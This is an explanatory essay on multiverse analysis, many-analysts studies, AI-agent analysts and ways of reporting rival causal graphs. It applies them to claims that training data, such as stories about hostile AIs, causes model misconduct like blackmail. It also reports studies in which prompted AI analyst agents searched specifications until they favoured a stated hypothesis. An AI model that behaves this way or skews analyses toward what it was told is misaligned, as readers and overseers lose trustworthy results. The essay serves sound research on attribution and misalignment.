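The comparison would be fair only if the models had learned to give bad medical advice equally well, since human answers may be harder for a model to imitate. It should also include test questions that resemble the training data, in case training on human answers limits the misalignment to such questions rather than preventing it. With 240 replies, a rate of 35% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a few training runs on each dataset should distinguish the two graphs. A rate of around 18% for the human-written bad advice would suggest that both properties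 contribute.

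## Multiverse analysis and its limits

Anyone who compares human-written with model-written bad advice as training data must pick a judge model, a threshold for misalignment, a learning rate and a set of test questions. Another team could reasonably pick differently and get a different answer. **Multiverse analysis** means running every defensible combination of such choices, each called a **universe**, and reporting all the results.

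### Running every defensible analysis

Steegen and colleagues introduced multiverse analysis under that name in 2016. They reanalysed a study that linked women's fertility and relationship status to outcomes such as political attitudes, using other ways the original authors might have processed the data. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman explain in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that these alternatives came from the original authors' earlier papers. Combining the alternatives gave between 120 and 210 analyses, each with its own p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect.

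Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, set out a procedure for multiverse analysis. A researcher lists each choice the analysis requires and the defensible options for it, combines the options in every possible way, removes the combinations that make no sense, runs the rest and plots the results. Three ways of measuring a variable, two of processing the data, three statistical models and two ways of fitting them make 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 universes. Some options are defensible separately but not together, such as a strict rule for discarding outliers and a complex model when the sample is small. Short and colleagues advise researchers to register the list, and the reasons for it, before they see any results.

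The usual plot for a multiverse analysis is the specification curve (Simonsohn and colleagues, 2020), which sorts the estimates from smallest to largest and marks below each one the choices that produced it. Simonsohn and colleagues used the example of a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026) report in *IPMAN* that the result depended on decisions such as whether to remove outliers. There were 1,728 universes, too many to draw legibly, so the published curve shows 250. Linde and colleagues propose drawing a decision tree instead, pruned to the choices that change the estimates most.

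In the two founding papers, Simonsohn and colleagues wanted a joint statistical test of the whole specification curve, while Steegen and colleagues did not want to reduce a multiverse to one number.

### Choices that change the question

A multiverse is only as good as the judgment that its options are interchangeable. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Guide to the Multiverse*, sort choices into three kinds:

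- **Equivalent** options should give the same answer apart from chance, like two equally reliable measures of the same thing. They belong in one multiverse.
- **Non-equivalent** options measure different things, estimate different effects or differ greatly in precision. The researcher should drop those that are clearly worse and analyse different effects separately.
- **Uncertain** options may or may not be equivalent, or differ without anyone knowing which is better. The researcher should explore them separately too.

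The effect of wrongly treating choices as arbitrary grows quickly with the number of choices. If five two-way choices each have a better option, only one of the 32 possible universes combines all five better options.

Del Giudice and Gangestad show the damage with simulated data on 300 people. The question is how much inflammation directly affects depression, and the true answer is 0.20 on a standardized scale. Two graphs disagree about fatigue:

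inflammation → fatigue ← depression

inflammation → fatigue → depression

Fatigue is a collider in the upper graph and a mediator in the lower one, so adjusting for it is appropriate only under the lower graph. The simulation used the upper graph, but both graphs imply the same pattern of associations, so an analyst could not tell from the data alone which was right.

A mechanical multiverse crossed 19 measures of inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers. Its 1,216 estimates ran from −0.16 to 0.25 with a median of 0.01, which looks like an unstable effect of about zero. Del Giudice and Gangestad then kept only two good measures and three outlier rules, and ran a separate multiverse of six analyses for each causal graph. With fatigue as a collider, every estimate lay between 0.14 and 0.16, somewhat below the true effect because the measures of inflammation were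 imperfect. With fatigue as a mediator, the estimates lay between −0.04 and 0.01. The results depended almost entirely on the direction of one arrow in the graph, and hardly at all on the choice of measure or outlier rule.

Analysis choices that change the causal graph belong in separate multiverses. Averaging results from two graphs gives an answer that is correct under neither, and hides that a particular experiment could show which graph is correct.

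### Testing one effect across several models

Once the graphs are separate, a researcher may want to know whether their estimates differ by more than chance would produce. A doctoral thesis, *Causal effect sensitivity across a multiverse of structural equation models*, develops a test of this for structural equation models, which are causal graphs with an equation for each variable in terms of its direct causes plus an error. The test compares estimates of the same effect from several competing models fitted to one dataset. If the estimates don't differ significantly, the researcher may be able to ignore the structural differences between the models. Otherwise, the conclusion needs a qualification.

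Any such test must allow for the fact that the estimates share their data. Suppose that one model puts an effect at 4 points and another puts it at 1, each with a standard error of 1.5. If the estimates were independent, the difference of 3 would have a standard error of 2.1 and prove little. But estimates from the same data tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.9 between them, the standard error is

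√(1.5² + 1.5² − 2 × 0.9 × 1.5 × 1.5) ≈ 0.67

and the models clearly disagree.

A test like this would suit outsiders who compare many released models but cannot retrain them. It would not show which of the statistical models is right. With a small sample, it could also miss a real difference between their results, and statistical models that all omit the same confounder can give the same wrong answer.

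### What disagreement between universes means

Gelman co-wrote the 2016 paper, and he and his co-authors now urge people not to take multiverses too seriously. Rohrer and colleagues think the method works well for criticizing a study but much less well for deciding what is true.

Critics' most serious objection is that if the specifications in a multiverse estimate different quantities, or estimands, their results should differ, and the spread overstates the uncertainty about any one of them. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) ran a multiverse of 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that findings in political science are not robust. When Auspurg reanalysed their work with a clear, fixed estimand, many of the models had no justification, and those models had produced much of the variability. In their rejoinder, as Linde and colleagues report, Ganslmeier and Vlandas described the method as a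 way to find out which decisions matter most. That is a reasonable use of the method, but a much smaller claim than their original one.

Readers may also mistake the share of universes that support a conclusion for the probability that it is true. Rohrer and colleagues call this the "illusion of probability", a term they take from a survey of multiverse plots. Some universes are more credible than others, and many are nearly identical, so adding a few more outlier rules can change the share without adding any evidence. The alternative is to count every result from a justified universe as possible, however rare it is. This avoids implying a probability, but one badly chosen universe can then widen the range of possible answers.

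Finally, researchers disagree about which analyses to include in a multiverse. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed three datasets on teenagers and concluded that any association between digital technology use and well-being is small. Twenge and colleagues (2022) rejected some of their analytic choices, built another specification curve from the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls.

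One reason to distrust the earlier curve, according to Del Giudice and Gangestad, is that Orben and Przybylski included more than 15,000 measures of well-being made from single questions or arbitrary subsets of a questionnaire. Reliability, the share of a measure's variance that is signal, is about 0.80 for one full questionnaire and about 0.14 for a single question. This noise shrinks a correlation in proportion to the square root of reliability, so a correlation of −0.20 with the full questionnaire would become about −0.08 with one question. The earlier curve was therefore probably biased towards zero, though this doesn't show by how much. The two teams also asked different questions, and a small association for all technology is compatible with a larger one for girls and social media.

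Defenders of the method have good replies when it is used for criticism. Rohrer and colleagues point out that a researcher who leaves the estimand vague can choose it after seeing the results, so a multiverse of everything that researcher might have published should include several estimands. The critic doesn't need to know which analyses the researcher tried. Short and colleagues similarly accept a broad multiverse for studying why findings in a literature disagree, and suggest a narrower one, limited to equivalent options, for testing a particular effect. Del Giudice and Gangestad require researchers to publish their reasons for every classification, which addresses the worry that sorting options invites cherry-picking.

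An attribution paper needs the narrower kind of multiverse analysis, which addresses a single question. Readers want to know whether certain data caused a behaviour, and a wide spread of answers to several questions would not tell them that.

### One task, three times

In a many-analysts study, independent teams create the universes. Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, recruited 146 research teams to estimate how a US policy for immigrants who had arrived as children affected their chance of working full-time. Every team did the task three times. They had almost complete freedom the first time, the organizers specified which people to compare the second time, and the third time the organizers also supplied a cleaned dataset.

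| | Free choice | Specified comparison | Specified comparison and cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range of estimates, weighted by precision | 3.1 points | 4.0 points | 2.4 points |
| Interquartile range, unweighted | 3.7 points | 4.3 points | 2.7 points |
| Median estimate, unweighted | 3.0 points | 3.2 points | 5.0 points |
| Interquartile range of sample size | 295,187 | 29,144 | About 0 |
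| Statistically significant estimates | 78% | 60% | 64% |

The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the results, surprisingly grew when the organizers specified the comparison. Only 20% to 25% of teams implemented the written definition of the affected group exactly. Their estimates tended to resemble those most teams later got from the cleaned data, while the other teams' estimates stayed closer to the earlier results. The 435 submissions used 333 different sets of control variables, but the choice had little effect on the estimates.

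Huntington-Klein and Portner conclude that data cleaning is a major source of disagreement. The evidence is good for the middle of the distribution of estimates but weaker for the whole distribution, because a few extreme estimates remained and the overall variance did not fall significantly. Closer agreement also doesn't make the estimates accurate. The median estimate rose from 3.2 to 5.0 points once every team used the same cleaned data, and any mistake in that data would have affected all of them.

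An attribution paper should include the list of removed documents or the code that selected them, because a written description of the filter is not enough. Two teams told to remove "stories about hostile AIs" would probably remove different documents.

### Universes from AI agents

Recruiting 146 teams is slow and expensive. AI agents can now write the code, fit the models and draft the report. In one experiment below, each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

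AI agents disagree for much the same reasons as people. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those that measured it in shares found that it fell 4.6% a year. This choice explained 95% of the variance in their answers. Choices also differed by model, with 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet measuring market efficiency by autocorrelation and every agent running Claude Opus using variance ratios.

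Written reviews from other agents hardly reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents five highly rated reports reduced it sharply, but largely because the agents imitated those reports. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars.

When AI agents run the analyses, their instructions can change the results. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets, and fixed the estimand each time. Some prompts called the hypothesis implausible, and others encouraged the agent to search for a specification that supported it. Between these extremes, the share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor rejected a third of all runs, including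 57% of those with the strongest encouragement. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving AI agents a stated belief could be enough to shift their estimates. They told agents to analyse the data rigorously but gave them opposing views, for example on whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The average gap between the two groups' estimates was 2.0 points, or 72% of the 2.8-point gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even after they shuffled the data to destroy any real relationship. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the agents' reports on four such questions, and 78% of a sample passed review by a majority of human reviewers.

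The two studies probably differ because their agents did different amounts of searching. Each of Miao and colleagues' agents fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The camps hardly differed in the first round but diverged as the search continued. The gap remained when the team fixed the quantity to estimate, so differences in estimand cannot fully explain it.

Miao and colleagues propose a statistic for judging a reported result against the analyses that someone could have run. Let T(A) be the result of analysis A on the actual data, t₀ the reported result, and Π a probability distribution over acceptable analyses. The **m-value** is

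m = 2 × min{P(T(A) ≤ t₀), P(T(A) ≥ t₀)}

with A drawn from Π. A p-value imagines new data and keeps the analysis fixed, whereas an m-value imagines new analyses and keeps the data fixed. To estimate Π for the immigration question, the team used 4,392 specifications that agents had tried and a reviewer had passed. Of the results that human teams had reported, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05, where one would expect 5% if those teams had drawn their analyses from Π.

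Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with selective reporting, but it may also mean that agents and people analyse data differently. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, no agent used a method that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study of similar questions, though the wording of the agents' instructions may have contributed. An m-value shows how unusual a result is among a particular set of agents' analyses. Treating the frequency of universes as a probability requires assuming that Π is the right distribution.

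Gao and Xiao reduce the risk of steering by dividing the work among four agents. The first lists the options for re-examining a published paper, the second rejects the invalid ones and chooses the statistical test before any estimate exists, the third runs the grid, and the fourth checks the code. They applied this to ten papers at a median cost of $56 per paper and obtained 1,755 estimates. The published effect usually kept its direction but often lost its significance, and for two papers no universe gave a significant effect in the published direction.

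Developers who use agents to trace a model's behaviour face the same risk when their prompt states a belief, such as "We think the science fiction in the training data caused this behaviour; please check." Bertran and colleagues reasonably ask researchers to publish their prompts along with their code.

### A grid for an attribution claim

The universes in an attribution study require vastly different amounts of compute. Once a team has an original and a retrained model, it can rescore their replies with another judge, move the threshold, try new prompts or recompute attribution scores with another estimator, all without further training. Changing the filler, learning rate, seed or model size requires new training runs. Testing another estimator by removal does too, because the team must remove different documents for each ranking.

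Varying the judge, prompt or threshold takes little compute, so a multiverse analysis can easily include many combinations of them. But even a thousand combinations applied to one pair of models rest on a single training comparison, so they cannot show whether another training seed would reverse the result.

Del Giudice and Gangestad's distinction between equivalent, nonequivalent and uncertain choices helps here. Two judges that match human raters equally well are equivalent. Estimators that assume different counterfactuals are nonequivalent, since Li and colleagues found that rankings under different counterfactuals could be almost unrelated even when computed exactly. Different fillers define different estimands, so each needs its own multiverse. The learning rate is an uncertain choice because a small increase reversed Wang and colleagues' comparison of two corpora, so results for each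 rate should be reported separately.

Suppose a team wants to know whether stories about hostile AIs make models choose misconduct more often in multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

| Choice | Options | New training? |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Original; stories replaced by non-fiction; stories replaced by other fiction | Yes |
| Learning rate | Lower; higher | Yes |
| Model size | Smaller; larger | Yes |
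| Passes through the corpus | One; two | Yes |
| Seed | Three | Yes |
| Question format | Multiple choice; open-ended | No |
| Scoring rule | Two | No |
| Threshold for misconduct | Two | No |

The full grid needs 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 72 training runs, and the team can evaluate each finished model in eight ways. If the team can do only 36 of these runs, it should use four of the eight combinations of learning rate, size and passes, chosen so that every option appears twice and every pair of options from different settings appears once. The table gives invented results for the corpus with non-fiction as filler, averaged over seeds and evaluations.

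| Learning rate | Model size | Passes | Fall in misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Larger | Two | 7 points |
| Higher | Smaller | One | 1 point |
| Lower | Larger | One | 2 points |
| Lower | Smaller | Two | 8 points |

The average fall is 7.5 points with two passes and 1.5 with one. Learning rate and size make almost no difference on average. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is 2 × √(2/3), or about 1.6 points, both for each fall and for the 6-point difference between one pass and two. That difference is therefore unlikely to be noise.

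However, with only half the grid run, the number of passes isn't the only possible explanation. Both large falls also occurred where the higher rate went with the larger model or the lower rate with the smaller one, so that pairing might be responsible instead. The team can find out by training the larger model at the higher rate with one pass. The fall should be about 1 point if the number of passes matters and about 7 if the pairing matters. This takes six more runs, using the original corpus and one filler with three seeds each.

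Suppose the team had decided in advance that a fall of less than 3 points would be too small to matter. Two of the four settings would then support the claim. Adding a setting with three passes and a similarly large fall would raise that share to 60%, but would not make the stories any more likely to be the cause. The useful finding is that the stories seem to matter when the model is trained on them more than once.

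Other patterns would expose other weaknesses:

| Result | What it would mean for the claim |
|---|---|
| The fall disappears under another scoring rule or threshold | The stories affect one score, but perhaps not the behaviour |
| The fall appears with non-fiction as filler but not with other fiction | Fiction in general may be responsible, not hostile AIs |
| Multiple-choice answers change but open-ended ones don't | The claim should be limited to multiple-choice answers |
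| Seeds differ by as much as the estimated fall | The team needs more runs before it can say anything |
| The fall is similar throughout | The claim is robust to these choices, but untested against any others |

The team should begin with the universes that need only one original and one retrained model. If the fall in misconduct disappears whenever the threshold changes, the team needs a better measure of misconduct before it does another 34 runs. If the grid grows much larger, the team can evaluate a sample of these universes instead of all of them. Short and colleagues list a software tool for drawing such samples.

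## How to report competing causal structures

A team that runs a separate multiverse analysis for each plausible causal graph gets several estimates of the same effect. It can report them all, give their range or average them. If nobody is confident about the graph, the team can instead work out which effects are consistent with the data. The value of any of these summaries depends on which graphs the team listed and how hard it tried to prove them wrong.

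### Four ways to summarize

Write τ_g for the estimated effect under graph g.

| Summary | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate per graph | τ₁, τ₂, …, τₖ | Readers have to judge how plausible each graph is |
| Range | min τ_g to max τ_g | A single implausible graph can stretch it |
| Weighted average | Σ w_g τ_g, with weights that add up to 1 | The weights may mostly reflect prior opinion |
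| Set of effects compatible with the data (IDA) | {τ_g : g fits the independences in the data} | It assumes there are no hidden common causes |

*From open science to credible science*, by Dee, Kimmel and colleagues, gives a separate estimate for each causal graph. The paper uses an experiment in New Mexico, in which shelters kept two thirds of the growing season's rain off grassland plots, to estimate how much of the drought's effect on plant growth passed through soil moisture. The experimenters assigned the shelters at random, which establishes the total effect, but they did not randomize soil moisture. An ablation has the same limit, since it establishes the dataset's effect on the model's behaviour but not the path that effect takes.

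Two coauthors each drew a causal graph. One graph implied adjusting for earlier vegetation and soil properties, and the other for rainfall, temperature and earlier vegetation cover. The drought's estimated effect through soil moisture was −1.68 under the first graph (95% interval −11.32 to 8.44) and 0.78 under the second (−4.17 to 5.84). The signs differ, but both intervals include zero. The largest reduction in either interval is about 13% of the drought's total effect of roughly −88. So whichever graph is right, soil moisture as measured seems to explain little of the total effect, although the result changed when the team let drought and moisture interact.

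Two graphs can also agree because both omit the same confounder. Dee and colleagues calculated that a hidden confounder could double the moisture effect if it explained about 3% of the remaining variation in both moisture and growth. They suggest that such a confounder might be masking a real effect, but doubling the effect from −1.68 would still leave it below 4% of the total.

Reporting only the range of estimates is shorter but loses information. In the invented example about content and format, removing flagged documents lowered an unwanted behaviour by 12 points. The content accounts for all 12 points if only content matters, for none if only format matters, and for 4 if both do. "Between 0 and 12" makes 9 look as well supported as 4, although none of the three graphs gives 9. The range also ignores sampling error. If the true graph is on a list fixed in advance, the union of every graph's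 95% confidence interval contains the true effect at least 95% of the time. If the team also uses the same data to choose which graphs stay on the list, the intervals have to be wider. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* describes a method that splits the allowed error equally between selecting graphs and estimating effects. The combined set can have a gap, such as when it contains zero and the values from 8 to 16, and the team should then report the gap.

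### Where the weights come from

Bayesian model averaging weights each graph by its probability given the data:

w_g = P(g | data) ∝ P(data | g) · P(g)

P(g) is the probability of graph g before seeing the data, and P(data | g) measures how well g predicted the data. *Bayesian Model Averaging for Causality Estimation and its Approximation* (Horii, 2021) shows that a probability-weighted average over candidate models is the optimal estimate from a Bayesian perspective, though it becomes hard to compute when there are many models.

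Kaptein simulated 6,400 datasets in which either of two variables might be the cause, and compared acting on the average across both graphs with acting on the more probable graph. Averaging did better overall, but its advantage shrank as samples grew. However, one of the two graphs was always correct, and the simulated data had the curved relationships or uneven noise that help reveal an arrow's direction. Kaptein acknowledges that no general method exists for calculating the weights for averaging, and that choosing a single graph can work better when the weights are badly calibrated.

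The content-and-format example shows how much the weights can depend on opinion. Its two ablations put the effect of content at 4 points, with a standard error of about 2.6. Suppose the team gives equal starting weights to a graph in which only format matters and one in which content matters too. It must also specify how large an effect of content it expected. With a normal prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 4 points, the graph with content ends up with a weight of 56%. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the same data give that graph only 30%, because it then puts much of its probability on effects far larger than the one observed.

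When two graphs imply the same data, the data cannot distinguish between them. *Bayesian causal inference in probit graphical models* (2020) describes using a uniform prior to give such graphs equal weight, which is a reasonable convention but not evidence that they are equally likely. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* warns that incompatible priors for the graphs' coefficients can make one of two equivalent graphs appear better supported.

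An average is most useful for decisions. If a team gives a 40% weight to an effect of 12 points and 60% to zero, the average of 4.8 can help it decide whether removing the documents is worthwhile. But the average would be a poor explanation of what caused the behaviour. Averaging can also lead to bad decisions. Kaptein describes two equally likely graphs with effects of opposite sign, where only a large action does any good. Acting on the average would mean doing almost nothing, which fails under both graphs.

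### Effects that the data allow

Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, wanted to know which genes affect a bacterium's production of vitamin B2, using only measurements. Their method became known as IDA, for "intervention calculus when the DAG is absent". It begins by testing which variables are independent of each other when others are held fixed. Several graphs usually fit the resulting pattern, with the same connections but with some arrows reversed. For each such graph g,

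τ_g = the coefficient of X in a regression of Y on X and the direct causes of X in g

or zero if Y is itself a direct cause of X. IDA returns all these values.

In the paper's worked example, three connections could point either way, but only four of the eight combinations fit the pattern of independences. X₁, the supposed cause, has no direct causes in one of these four graphs, X₂ as its direct cause in two, and X₄ in one, so estimating its possible effects takes only three different regressions. The smallest absolute value among the estimates is a lower bound on the size of the effect, and if all the estimates are positive, the effect must be positive. Listing every graph is practical for up to about ten variables. For more, a faster version of the method finds the same distinct estimates by considering only the possible direct causes of X₁.

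Suppose researchers measured three things for many released models: the share of hostile AI stories in the training corpus (X), how strongly the model expects AIs to misbehave (M), and its blackmail rate (W). The data fit a chain in which X and W are related only through M, with slopes of 0.5 from X to M and 0.8 from M to W. IDA returns {0, 0.4} as the possible effects of X on W, so the data alone do not establish any effect. But a finished model's expectations cannot have changed the corpus it trained on, and ruling out the arrow from M to X leaves only 0.4. *Data-Driven Causal Effect Estimation Based on Graphical Causal Modelling* (2022) notes that knowing the direction of some arrows can greatly reduce the uncertainty.

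The answer of 0.4 still assumes no hidden common causes. If developers' caution affected both X and M, the independences would be the same even if the stories had no effect. Outsiders can rarely measure a developer's caution, so IDA is a weak basis for attributing a commercial model's behaviour. It may be more useful for choosing which ablation to run, much as *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (Nandy, Maathuis and Richardson, 2014) recommends it for choosing which genes to test.

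### Choosing the graphs

None of these summaries can account for a graph that nobody considered. DAGWOOD can generate variations on a team's own graph, but other people may suggest causes that are not on it. *Reflection on modern methods* (Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues, 2022) describes a workshop on how online consultations affect patients' use of hospitals in England. The 20 participants included patients, doctors, health service managers and people from industry. They brainstormed causes and outcomes, then focused on one outcome and discussed which arrows to leave out. The researchers separately drew a graph from published studies, asked participants to comment on it, and combined the results.

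The researchers and participants identified seven of the same confounders. The researchers also identified six that the participants missed, such as the doctor's clinical experience. Only the participants identified how well patients speak English and how comfortable they are with digital technology. The workshop lasted only two and a half hours, and the researchers had to finish checking the omitted arrows themselves.

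Rodrigues and colleagues put all 15 confounders into one final graph. That works when people have thought of different confounders, but when they disagree about the direction of an arrow, a combined graph would hide the dispute. For an attribution claim, the people who chose the pretraining data, ran the later training and wrote the tests would probably each notice different causes, so each should draw a graph separately before they discuss them.

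Simulation can show whether a rival causal graph could have produced the result. In some studies of people with diabetes, obese smokers die at lower rates than normal-weight smokers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that obese smokers die at 3% a year and healthy normal-weight smokers at 2%. If a fifth of the normal-weight smokers have lost weight through lung disease and die at 10% a year, the average for the normal-weight group is 3.6%. Obesity then looks protective even though it only does harm. The simulation is a good reason to list the graph in which lung disease causes both weight loss and death, although it does not show that lung disease explains the real pattern.

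Researchers can also simulate an experiment before running it. If the true effect of content is 4 points and the standard error is 2.6, the two ablations in the example would give a statistically significant result only about a third of the time. Raising that rate to 80% would take slightly more than three times as many runs.

A team should decide in advance when to stop adding graphs. It could merge graphs that give the same estimate and the same predictions for every experiment it might run. Many graphs share an adjustment set, so *Bayesian estimation of causal effects from observational categorical data* (2025) can average over adjustment sets. The team could then consult new people until two in a row add nothing that would change the conclusion. Instead of adding a graph for each unknown common cause, the team can state how strong such a cause would have to be to change the result, as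 Dee and colleagues did.

### Testing the graphs

Some graphs make predictions that existing data can contradict. If X affects W only through M, and all the relationships are linear, the correlation between X and W should equal the X-M correlation times the M-W correlation. If those are 0.6 and 0.5, it should be 0.3. A correlation of 0.5 would suggest another path from X to W or a common cause. But with only 30 models, the gap between 0.3 and 0.5 would not be statistically significant, so this test is weak for comparing a few dozen releases.

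Passing such a test is weaker evidence about a graph than failing it. Ellison and Rhoma (2025), in *Directed acyclic graphs as conceptual and analytical tools*, point out that agreement with the data does not prove a graph correct, and suggest identifying all the other graphs that agree equally well. Graphs that imply the same independences will all pass or all fail, however large the sample. Stronger assumptions about the noise can sometimes distinguish them. For example, *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* explains that the direction of the arrows can be identified if every variable has the same amount of noise. Changing a variable's units can destroy that equality, which makes the assumption hard to defend for a variable such as a judge's score from 0 to 100.

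A negative control is a comparison in which the claimed cause should have no effect. If removing stories about hostile AI lowers arithmetic scores as well as blackmail rates, the removal may have damaged the model generally. If removing random documents lowers blackmail rates just as much, the stories' content was probably not responsible. A negative control that shows no effect rules out only the causes that would have affected it. Unchanged arithmetic scores, for instance, are not evidence about whether fiction in general affects blackmail.

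The best test is an intervention for which the graphs predict different results. In the content-and-format example, the team removed dialogues that lacked the flagged content. It could also rewrite the 8,000 flagged dialogues as prose, keeping their content. The table shows the predicted fall in the behaviour, in percentage points.

| Graph | Other dialogues removed | Flagged dialogues rewritten as prose |
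|---|---|---|
| Only content matters | 0 | 0 |
| Only format matters | 15 | 12 |
| Both matter and their effects add | 10 | 8 |
| Both matter, but content acts only in dialogues | 10 | 12 |

Rewriting would separate the last two possibilities by 4 points, compared with 0.8 for removing only the flagged prose. Rewriting might also change tone or phrasing, so the team should include a control in which it rewrites dialogues as other dialogues.

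### A one-page report

The form below is a synthesis that nobody has yet tested on attribution papers. Most of its items come from Dee and colleagues' checklist for ecologists, which includes an estimand, a causal graph with alternatives, tests of the assumptions and the limits of the claim. The form also has a row for failed predictions. The entries are for the invented example, where each measured fall has a standard error of 2 points.

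| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Change in the behaviour rate if the 10,000 flagged documents had lacked the flagged content but kept their format, with the model retrained |
| Root graph | removal → content → behaviour |
| Rival graphs and reasons | Only format matters, or both do, because 8,000 of the documents are dialogues; the scorer may also rate conversational replies more harshly |
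| What the team varied | Removal of the flagged documents; removal of 10,000 other dialogues |
| Estimated effect of content under each graph | Content only: 12 points. Format only: 0. Both: 4, with a standard error of 2.6. Biased scorer: also 4, but some of the 8 points for format would be scoring error |
| Failed predictions | "Content only" predicted no fall without the other dialogues, but the rate fell by 10 points. "Format only" predicted 15, and the gap of 5 is within the noise |
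| Untested assumptions | The effects add; the other dialogues match the flagged ones except in content; removing documents has no effect in itself; the scorer treats all formats alike |
| How far the claim extends | This corpus, model size, training setup and scorer |

The team can therefore say that removing the flagged documents lowered the measured rate by 12 points, and that content alone does not explain the fall. It cannot yet say that content contributed. The form also makes it fairly clear that the next step is to do more runs and use a different scorer.

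The wording of a claim should depend on which rivals the evidence has ruled out.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is more common where the data are more common | "is associated with" |
| An attribution score ranks the data highly | "this method estimates that the data contributed", with the estimand stated |
| Removing the data changes the score by more than noise | "removing these documents lowered the score in this setup" |
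| Further experiments rule out the main rival explanations | "this content caused part of the behaviour, under these settings" |

Researchers need evidence from other learning rates, seeds and model sizes before they can drop "under these settings" from a claim. To replace "part of" with "most of", they need an estimate of how large that part is.

### Cost, endless lists and ritual

Dee and colleagues concede that such planning and reporting takes time, in a system that rewards fast publication. In attribution, filling in the form takes little effort, but the extra training runs may be very expensive. A team that can't afford them can still publish the narrower claim that its existing runs support. The form can also save money, since simulating the two ablations would have shown the team that it needed more seeds. When researchers only compare existing models, software can automate much of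 the process. DAGassist, a package for the statistical language R, takes a causal graph and a regression, flags variables that the regression should not control for, and prints the original and corrected estimates side by side. In its demonstration, each extra year of education is associated with 0.122 fewer children in the original regression, and with 0.080 fewer once the software stops controlling for mediators such as income and marriage. The comparison depends on the graph being right, so researchers would have to repeat it for each rival graph.

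Another objection is that there are too many possible graphs to list. Three variables allow 25 causal graphs, and five allow 29,281. But the order of events in training rules out many arrows, and many of the remaining graphs give the same estimate. Ellison and Rhoma argue that a graph of a real process should include every relevant variable, even unmeasured ones, but they accept that someone estimating a single effect can usually concentrate on the most important biases. A short list may still omit the true graph, so the form has a row for untested assumptions.

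The most serious objection is that researchers may fill in the form as a formality. Ellison and Rhoma warn that causal graphs could be used for "virtue signaling", and the medical reviews found that many researchers published a graph and then did not follow it. A large graph can also impress readers who cannot check it. Ellison and Rhoma describe a review of 144 published graphs in which the reviewers miscounted variables or arrows in 39% of cases.

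No form can prevent this, but some entries are harder to fake than others. A team can easily draw an arrow and call it plausible. It takes a greater risk by publishing, before the runs begin, what each graph predicts and which result would make it withdraw the claim. The team could still choose weak rival graphs that are sure to lose, so someone who doubts the claim should choose at least one of the rivals.
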